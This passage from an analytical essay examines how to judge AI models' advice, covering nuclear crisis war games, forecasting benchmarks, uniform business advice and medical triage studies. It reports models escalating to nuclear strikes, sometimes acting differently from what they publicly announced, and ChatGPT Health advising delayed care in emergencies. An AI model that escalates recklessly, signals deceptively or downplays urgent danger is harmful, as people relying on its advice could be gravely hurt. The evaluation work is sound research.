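Any of these could spoil the steel embargo, but only some involve consequence-blind reasoning. An adviser who recommends the embargo because one worked against a smaller country is repeating a habit, much as a model does when it tells someone to walk to the car wash. An adviser so intent on stopping the steel shipments that it never considers the rival's next move is also consequence-blind. But an adviser who has never heard of the third country's mills only lacks a fact, and a government that refuses on principle to sell steel for warships may know that the rival will get its ships anyway. If the government announces that the rival will run out of steel by spring, the rival can start stockpiling. The car wash question has no counterpart to this kind of self-defeating prediction.

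The delay also makes the embargo harder to judge. If the rival has eight months of steel in stock, its shipyards will stay busy for that long whether or not the embargo eventually works. An adviser therefore has to work out what results the government should expect and when. Otherwise ministers may abandon a policy that is working or persist with one that isn't.

Effects can also reinforce each other. The rival might retaliate by withholding a metal that the government's electronics firms need. Those firms lose money, voters demand a tougher line, the government widens the embargo, and the rival retaliates again. An adviser could predict each step correctly and still miss that the steps form a loop.

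Some actions are hard to undo. Once the third country has expanded its mills, lifting the embargo may not bring the rival back as a customer. This can make it right to wait even when acting now looks favourable. Take the government that values fewer warships at 40 units and loses 10 by imposing the embargo. If it acts now, the embargo works with probability 0.34, so the expected gain is

$$0.34\times 40-10=3.6.$$

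Suppose its spies could find out within a month whether the third country would sell to the rival. There is a 0.3 chance that it wouldn't, and in that case the embargo works with probability 0.9. If the third country would sell, the government drops the idea and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.3\times(0.9\times 40-10)=7.8,$$

more than twice as much, provided the month itself costs little. An adviser who compares only an embargo now with no embargo at all will recommend the wrong thing without making any mistake in the arithmetic.

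These figures assume a 0.7 chance that the rival finds a new supplier, which is a guess. For this government, acting now beats doing nothing as long as the chance is below about 0.81, so the comparison holds even if the guess is somewhat wrong. For a government that values fewer warships at only 20, the limit is 0.5. Ministers may also disagree about the value, and could reasonably want different advice. The navy wants fewer enemy ships, the trade ministry wants to protect steelworkers' jobs, and the foreign ministry may mostly want to look firm to an ally.

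### How to tell good advice from bad

An examiner could grade advice on an embargo by asking experts to rate it, playing it out in a simulation, checking the adviser's forecasts, or waiting to see what happens.

Experts can judge the reasoning as well as the recommendation, as they do in the US Army War College's oral exam. But they may favour advice that sounds like their own, and they often disagree. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and has no answer key. It also has no expert answers for comparison, because experts can disagree so starkly that a fair sample would have to be large. Experts can also agree and still be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' forecasts for about two decades and found that many did little better than simple rules.

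A simulation has an opponent and an ending, and researchers can run it many times. However, someone has to write the rules that determine which actions succeed. Advice that wins the simulation is good only to the extent that the rules resemble the real world, and there is little evidence about nuclear war to check them against.

Forecasts are easier to mark because events eventually settle them. A common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives event $i$ a probability $f_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over $N$ events

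$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2.$$

A perfect Brier score is zero, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. If an event's true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is $p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2$. This is lowest when $f=p$, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate rather than exaggerating.

Models have become good at forecasting. ForecastBench tests them with questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. In October 2025 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. At the rate of progress then, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, and much stronger models have come out since.

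But accurate forecasts are only part of good advice. Many of ForecastBench's questions concern things like economic statistics and share prices, which the forecaster doesn't affect. An adviser has to forecast what will happen both if the government imposes the embargo and if it doesn't, and only one of those forecasts can be checked. Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser correctly warns that the third country will sell to the rival, the government might pay the third country not to. The warning would then count as a forecasting error, even though it was useful.

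The remaining option is to wait for the outcome. This measures what the government cares about, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the advice was, because chance also affects whether a gamble works. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent. An examiner would need nearly 400 decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, and no government imposes that many embargoes. People also revise their aims afterwards, as Merton noted, like the rider who was thrown from a horse and claimed to be "simply dismounting".

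### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The best-known recent simulation includes an opponent, forecasts and a winner. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

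The two states are fictional but resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and an actual action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from written descriptions of 30 actions. Each action had a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Restoring the pre-crisis positions was 0, a full conventional war was 100, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other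 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

The table shows each model's wins against the other two. The last three columns give the share of each model's games, including those against itself, in which it reached each level.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | 450 or above (nuclear strike) | 850 or above (threat to cities) | 1,000 (all-out war) |
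|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 escalated steadily and often threatened the opponent's cities, but it never launched an all-out attack. At low levels of escalation it usually did what it had announced, but at the nuclear levels it usually went further, and its opponents didn't learn to expect this. Gemini 3 Flash did what it had announced only half the time and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

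GPT-5.2 changed the most, from a median peak of 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest choice was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. In the 28 cases where a model took an action at 450 or above and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated only four times.

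### How much the rules explain

The 95 per cent figure counts every action numbered 450 or higher. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also describes whole games, which typically lasted more than ten turns, and one strike was enough for a game to count. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11 per cent of the time.

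*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* mainly criticises a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear levels, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more violent. These accidents occurred 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen less violent actions, a final warning in one and several battlefield strikes in the other. The 14 per cent in the table therefore reflects accidents as well as GPT-5.2's choices.

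The rules also favoured force, since the more forceful side usually gained territory. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a news report on the games, reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, questioned whether the design encouraged escalation. The written scenarios also favoured force. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came on the fourth turn of that scenario and was consistent with this briefing.

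The models were also playing characters, which an adviser to a real government wouldn't normally do. Premier Beta is a risk-taker with a fondness for dramatic gestures, and Gemini referred to that personality when it explained its moves. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the characters don't explain everything. The rules don't explain everything either, because they rewarded force in every game and GPT-5.2 could still play 40 turns against itself without a strike.

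Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions, and that the games with deadlines also had different stories. Some of the apparent effect of a deadline may come from being told that the regime is about to fall.

### Foreseeing a war and choosing it

A nuclear strike wouldn't prove that a model had missed the consequences, even if the games had been perfectly realistic. In one game, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would win all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous and could invite retaliation, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited strike and won. Many people would find the choice appalling, but GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the result under the game's rules.

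The forecasts are better evidence because they separate a model's expectations from its preferences. This table gives the size of the forecast errors in points on the 1,000-point scale. A positive bias means opponents were, on average, more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
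| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but "within 50 points" is a generous standard because everything from restoring the pre-crisis positions to all-out conventional war lies between 0 and 100. A model that predicted a border incursion (50) on every turn would count as right whenever the opponent stayed below the nuclear levels. The comparison between models also isn't entirely fair, because Gemini played more games with deadlines, in which opponents could suddenly jump several hundred points.

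GPT-5.2, the most restrained model when there was no deadline, consistently underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. Some of its restraint may therefore have come from poor foresight, and its peaceful moves would have made its foresight look better than it was. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression, which may explain some of its own.

A few of the mistakes look like consequence-blindness. Near the end of one game, Claude was winning comfortably against GPT-5.2. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that desperation might override this, and then forecast only a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had identified the danger without giving it enough weight, like the model that mentioned the car had to go into the wash but still recommended walking. But a single surprise is weak evidence, because a forecaster who must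 name one action will not choose one with a one in five chance if another is more likely, and the less likely action will still happen a fifth of the time.

One of Payne's other examples is less convincing. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might be hiding a real attack, but predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 then destroyed Gemini's side. Payne presents this as a failure to act on a danger Gemini had identified, but this was one of the two games that ended in an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which is also a threat, so Gemini's forecast was more accurate than the ending suggests.

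GPT-5.2's transformation under a deadline is ambiguous too. Payne sees it as a safety problem, because a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That worry is reasonable for anyone relying on the restraint. But a deadline also changes what restraint leads to, because a side that holds back can still recover with many turns left but not on the last one. An adviser who ignored that difference would be failing to foresee the consequences of restraint.

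### Earlier war games and single questions

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated conflicts where the options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took extreme ones.

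The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They also failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents. This failure is stronger evidence about foresight than the aggression is, because an adviser who expects every opponent to behave alike can't predict how a particular one will respond.

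Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, a set of scenarios and asked what a named state should do in each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. A buyer who read only Payne's headline figure would expect something very different. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts games instead of actions, and part presumably because a single question has no territory to win and no opponent who has just attacked.

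The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 per cent of the escalation prompts, so an official who asked it twice could easily get conflicting advice. But the most consistent of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

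The language a model uses can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* proposes asking in Japanese, and some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, a result that Jensen and colleagues cite. Since the military facts are the same in both languages, the advice in at least one of them must depend on something other than the strike's consequences.

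### Advice that stays the same

By contrast, models' business advice seems to change too little from company to company. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave models seven common business dilemmas, such as whether to offer something distinctive or sell a standard product cheaply, and whether to use technology to help workers or to replace them. The models mostly preferred offering something distinctive, helping workers and planning for the long term, whatever the company was like.

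Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the trials covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations. The models had to pick one of two options. The researchers reasoned that the choices would vary if the advice depended on each company's details. The choices mostly didn't vary, and in many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for the pros and cons first. Adding a detailed company description reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

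This resembles a failure of selectivity. Differentiation probably suits a cheesemaker with a famous name, but not a company that sells road salt to town councils, because the councils will buy whatever salt is cheapest. If a model recommends differentiation to the cheesemaker 95 per cent of the time and to the salt company 90 per cent, its selectivity is 0.05, which means the decisive difference between the companies has almost no effect on its advice.

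The comparison is an inference, because Romasanta and colleagues measured how much the advice varied, not how often it was right. If most of the companies they described would have done better by differentiating, then similar advice for most of them was correct. Measuring selectivity would require pairs of companies with clearly different right answers, and such clear pairs are rarer in business strategy than in errands.

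Forcing a choice can also make advice look more uniform than it is. Suppose a model assigns differentiation a 90 per cent chance of being the better strategy for the cheesemaker and a 55 per cent chance for the salt company. It will pick differentiation for both, so the recorded advice will be identical even though the facts changed the model's estimate considerably. Li and colleagues could detect such changes in the car wash question because they read the models' internal probabilities. A consultant who could speak freely would presumably tell the salt company that the case for differentiation was weak.

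Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. In its summary, the University of Duisburg-Essen advises managers to treat such a mixed recommendation as a warning sign. It may be one, since a model can recommend both options without considering the consequences of either. But Jensen and colleagues have some evidence that fixed options can exclude sensible advice. They put 17 of their questions to all eight models again, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 40 of their 136 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation, as human negotiators also do.

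Models do respond to at least some context. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the name of the state asking for advice, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear policies. In the follow-up check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But without an answer key, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from good judgement rather than prejudice.

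If the trendslop result does reflect a failure of selectivity, it is plausibly linked to the car wash mistake. McBride (2026) describes language models as "mean articulation machines", whose strengths and weaknesses both come from their sensitivity to how often patterns appear in the training text. Business writing often praises differentiation, and writing about short trips presumably often mentions walking. Following the most common pattern too readily would then lead a model to make both mistakes, which is the kind of shared cause that premise 1 requires. But the same tendency also produces many correct answers, and the explanation doesn't show that a model that makes one mistake will also make the other.

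### Advice with measured results

Models have sometimes done well in comparisons with humans on strategic judgement. In 2024, evidence from a leading start-up accelerator and a start-up competition suggested that models could write and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This is encouraging, but entrepreneurs and investors often misjudge start-ups themselves.

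A stricter test is to play against people who want to win. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make promises and then move at the same time. Cicero had to persuade its opponents and anticipate when they would betray it, so its results are good evidence of strategic foresight within the game. However, its language model mainly handled the conversation, while a separate planning component predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. An everyday reasoning question, such as one about car washes, would have tested the language model instead of the planning component.

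The most informative study of advice to real businesses is a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, which Nicholas Otis and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, then compared revenues and profits. Random assignment makes it much easier to judge advice by its results, because luck affects both groups equally and averages out over hundreds of businesses.

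On average, the mentor made no difference. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the analysis, while struggling owners did 8 to 10 per cent worse than similar owners without the mentor. The researchers first suggested that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. Their later analysis put more weight on which advice the owners followed. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which can easily lose money for a shop with thin margins.

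The generic suggestions sound like trendslop, and a better adviser might have warned a struggling owner against a price cut. But the successful owners had access to the same mentor and apparently chose the advice that suited their businesses. The trial therefore measured the owners' foresight as well as the model's. A score on an everyday test describes only the model, so it couldn't have shown which owners the mentor would help or harm.

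## Medical advice as a test case

Doctors often agree on what a patient should do, so medical advice is easier to mark than advice on an embargo. Researchers can compare a model's exam scores, its advice and what people do with that advice. Medicine is therefore a good place to look for evidence on premise 3, even though these studies used medical tests instead of everyday ones. If exam questions about an illness don't predict good advice about that illness, there is little reason to expect questions about errands to.

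### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026, partly to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician, a decision doctors call triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health within days of the launch, when it ran on the thinking version of GPT-5-mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

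The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history, the other with added findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 cases, three doctors independently chose among four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. The doctors also co-wrote the study, but they worked from published guidelines and agreed closely. They settled on a single right answer in half the cases and accepted two neighbouring levels in the rest.

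The researchers put each case to ChatGPT Health 16 times, always in a new conversation, which produced 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether someone had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious".

Where there was a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It was right 93 per cent of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could stay at home, it was right only 35 per cent of the time, usually because it recommended an unnecessary appointment. For emergencies, it was right 48 per cent of the time, and the other 33 of the 64 answers told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

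Those 64 answers were about only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a supplementary test, the researchers asked about four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery.

| Emergency | Information given | Answers that delayed care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
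| Asthma attack | Symptoms and findings | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and findings | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

Adding the textbook emergencies to the other two lowers the share of delayed care from 52 to 17 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice, because the researchers chose the illnesses instead of sampling real patients. The difference between illnesses is more informative. Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the tool struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious" (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*).

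The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health's answer described the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. As in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the car wash, the relevant fact appeared but did not change the recommendation.

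ChatGPT Health seems to have missed the consequences here, but it may instead have estimated the risk and treated it as acceptable. A separate forecast could have shown which happened, but the researchers didn't ask for one.

The ketoacidosis answers are odder because accurate extra information made them worse. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health always chose the emergency department. When also given the blood results, it sometimes called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring and recommended waiting. Four of the five wrong answers were about a Black patient. The study found no significant effect of race overall, but it recorded too few errors to rule one out.

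The test format may have made the advice look worse than it would be in ordinary use. ChatGPT Health had to choose one level of care, whereas in a normal conversation it could tell the patient to see a doctor tomorrow but go to hospital immediately if breathing gets harder. It also couldn't ask questions first. But real patients often describe their symptoms less clearly than these cases did. No separate group of doctors took the test, so the results don't show how much better a doctor would have done.

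Newer models seem to do better on similar questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results on respiratory questions, including 50 high-risk answers from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in four of its 50 answers (8 per cent), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the gap between 52 and 8 per cent doesn't measure progress.

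### Familiar cases with a fact changed

Researchers can change a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong, to test whether models also repeat familiar answers to medical questions. Soffer and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025).

In the best-known puzzle that Soffer and colleagues used, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. People who assume that surgeons are men miss that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Soffer and colleagues rewrote the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

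The researchers also changed an ethical dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version the parents agree to it, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

The surgeon mistake partly resembles the car wash mistake, since a familiar pattern seems to determine the answer in both. But the rewritten puzzle states the decisive fact, while the reader has to infer it in the car wash question. Identifying the surgeon also isn't a recommendation, so the surgeon mistake can't be consequence-blind as defined here.

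The transfusion mistake is a closer match for the cases in CORE-100 where a model kept choosing the cautious action after the researchers had removed the reason for it. The models recommended an action that no longer had a purpose, and a hospital that followed the advice might go to court against parents who had already agreed to the transfusion.

Famous puzzles appear many times in the text that models learn from, which probably makes models unusually likely to give the habitual answer. Few real patients resemble a famous puzzle so closely. The ChatGPT Health study is a more ordinary comparison, since each of its scenarios had a version with extra findings.

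For a patient with a sore throat, the findings included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Thirteen of 16 answers recommended more urgent care than necessary when the findings were left out, and none did when they were included. ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation when a relevant fact changed, which paired scoring rewards.

Another patient, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. When ChatGPT Health had only the patient's account, it displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 conversations. It never displayed the banner when the researchers added normal blood results, even though such results don't make a suicidal patient any safer. In one answer, it told the patient that the results didn't suggest a medical cause for the thoughts, which may be true but has little to do with the danger.

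This is nearly the reverse of the car wash failure, where a fact that should have decided the answer had too little effect. Here an irrelevant fact had a large effect. ChatGPT Health may have treated normal results as reassuring whatever the complaint, which would help with a sore throat but do harm here. However, only the banner disappeared, and ChatGPT Health still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the three doctors considered acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as a feature of the platform, so a separate component may control it. If so, a reasoning test of the model wouldn't have revealed the problem.

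Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only four of the 14. It was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't.

The opinions of friends and family had a smaller effect. Where two levels of care were acceptable, the share of answers that changed level rose from 3 to 13 per cent with the addition of such an opinion. Most of the changed answers were still acceptable. The opinions had no significant effect in cases with a single right answer.

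### What people do with a model's help

A patient has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested all three steps with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

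The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

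Much of the loss happened because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and even when they did, many participants left it out of their answers. When the models had the full scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition nearly every time.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions users listed, average (95% interval) | Chose the right level of care, alone |
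|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| No model assigned | | | 0.55–0.67 | |

The order of the models changes from one column to the next. Tested alone, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and Command R+ was the worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Still, testing the models alone would have given a buyer little idea which one would help patients most.

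Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

In these conversations, a patient may leave out a fact that nobody else knows, such as how suddenly a headache began. The model then has to realise that the fact matters and ask for it. A one-answer test about errands gives a model no reason to ask anything. The car wash question, for example, leaves out a fact that nearly everyone knows, so a model can supply it without asking.

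Two common substitutes for testing with real people also failed to predict the results. One was a set of 236 medical licensing exam questions on the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on questions about a condition, but its users were right less than 20 per cent of the time.

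The researchers then replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients were right more often than real people, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. If simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about two or three points better. The two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relation.

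These comparisons were mainly between medical scenarios, since there were only three models. They show that a model's exam score on gallstones is a poor guide to how people with gallstones will fare when they use it. They don't show that a much better model would fail to help, and all three models are old, so a current one may ask better questions. But the study gives a reason to define the criterion as what people do after using a model. A test of the model alone, whether about medicine or car washes, doesn't measure how people use the model's answers.

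### Very hard diagnoses

Microsoft's MAI-DxO provides the best evidence on the other side. It makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. Arguing against the leading diagnosis addresses a known weakness. In a 2026 study described by M3 Global Research, models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible.

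*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an early version on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO was given only two or three sentences about each patient. A second model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when MAI-DxO requested it. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and counted it as correct if any difference would leave treatment largely unchanged. Running on OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO got up to 85.5 per cent of the cases right, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent.

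Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83 per cent of complex cases. Doctors were right in 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent.

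The doctors were generalists working alone, although specialists or teams would usually handle cases this hard. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO beats a good hospital. But MAI-DxO was far better than the doctors at working out which facts it needed, a skill that neither the car wash question nor a licensing exam requires.

Most of this ability seems to come from the underlying model. GPT-5 scored 78.9 per cent on the complex cases without the panel, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The panel added about four points, which matches the 83 per cent result. It helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72 to almost 87 per cent. On the emergency department cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent with or without the panel.

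Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, because many were published after the models they tested had been trained. That precaution is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

### How good diagnosis and missed urgency can coexist

Part of the explanation is that MAI-DxO used large models that could ask for more information, while ChatGPT Health used a smaller one that had to answer at once. Nobody seems to have published results for the same system on both tests, so MAI-DxO might have handled the asthma attack correctly.

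Diagnosis and triage also differ in a way that better models wouldn't change. Diagnosis identifies what is wrong with the patient now, which in a world model is the present situation $s$. Triage requires a forecast of what will happen if the patient waits, so it depends on $P(s'\mid s,\text{wait})$, the chances of the situations that could follow. ChatGPT Health, for example, identified the ketoacidosis but still sometimes recommended waiting.

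MAI-DxO's test scored the final diagnosis and added up the estimated cost of tests and visits, but it didn't score that forecast. The findings came from a fixed case file, so the patient didn't get worse if the panel took time to order another scan. Even for the emergency department cases, the reported results measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the patient got treatment in time.

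Good triage also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let $q$ be the probability that waiting leads to serious harm that prompt treatment would prevent. Let $H$ be the size of that harm and $C$ the cost of a trip to the emergency department, in the same units. The patient should go now if

$$qH>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{C}{H}.$$

If the harm is 100 times as bad as the trip, the patient should go when the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. A model might correctly estimate the chance at 5 per cent, conclude that the patient will probably be fine, and recommend waiting. That advice would be wrong even for the 19 in 20 patients who came to no harm, because the risk was above 1 per cent when they asked.

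ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it made this kind of mistake. It wrote that the asthma patient's findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the attack was "not clearly life-threatening". Both statements can be true of a patient who should go to hospital immediately. A test of diagnostic skill measures whether a model picks the most likely diagnosis, so a model could do very well on it even if its threshold for calling something an emergency were much too high.

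MAI-DxO's simulated patients were also easier to deal with than real ones. The model holding the case file answered in precise clinical language and had every relevant fact available. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants often left out important symptoms, and simulated patients made the models look better than they were. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

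### Whether an everyday test would have predicted these results

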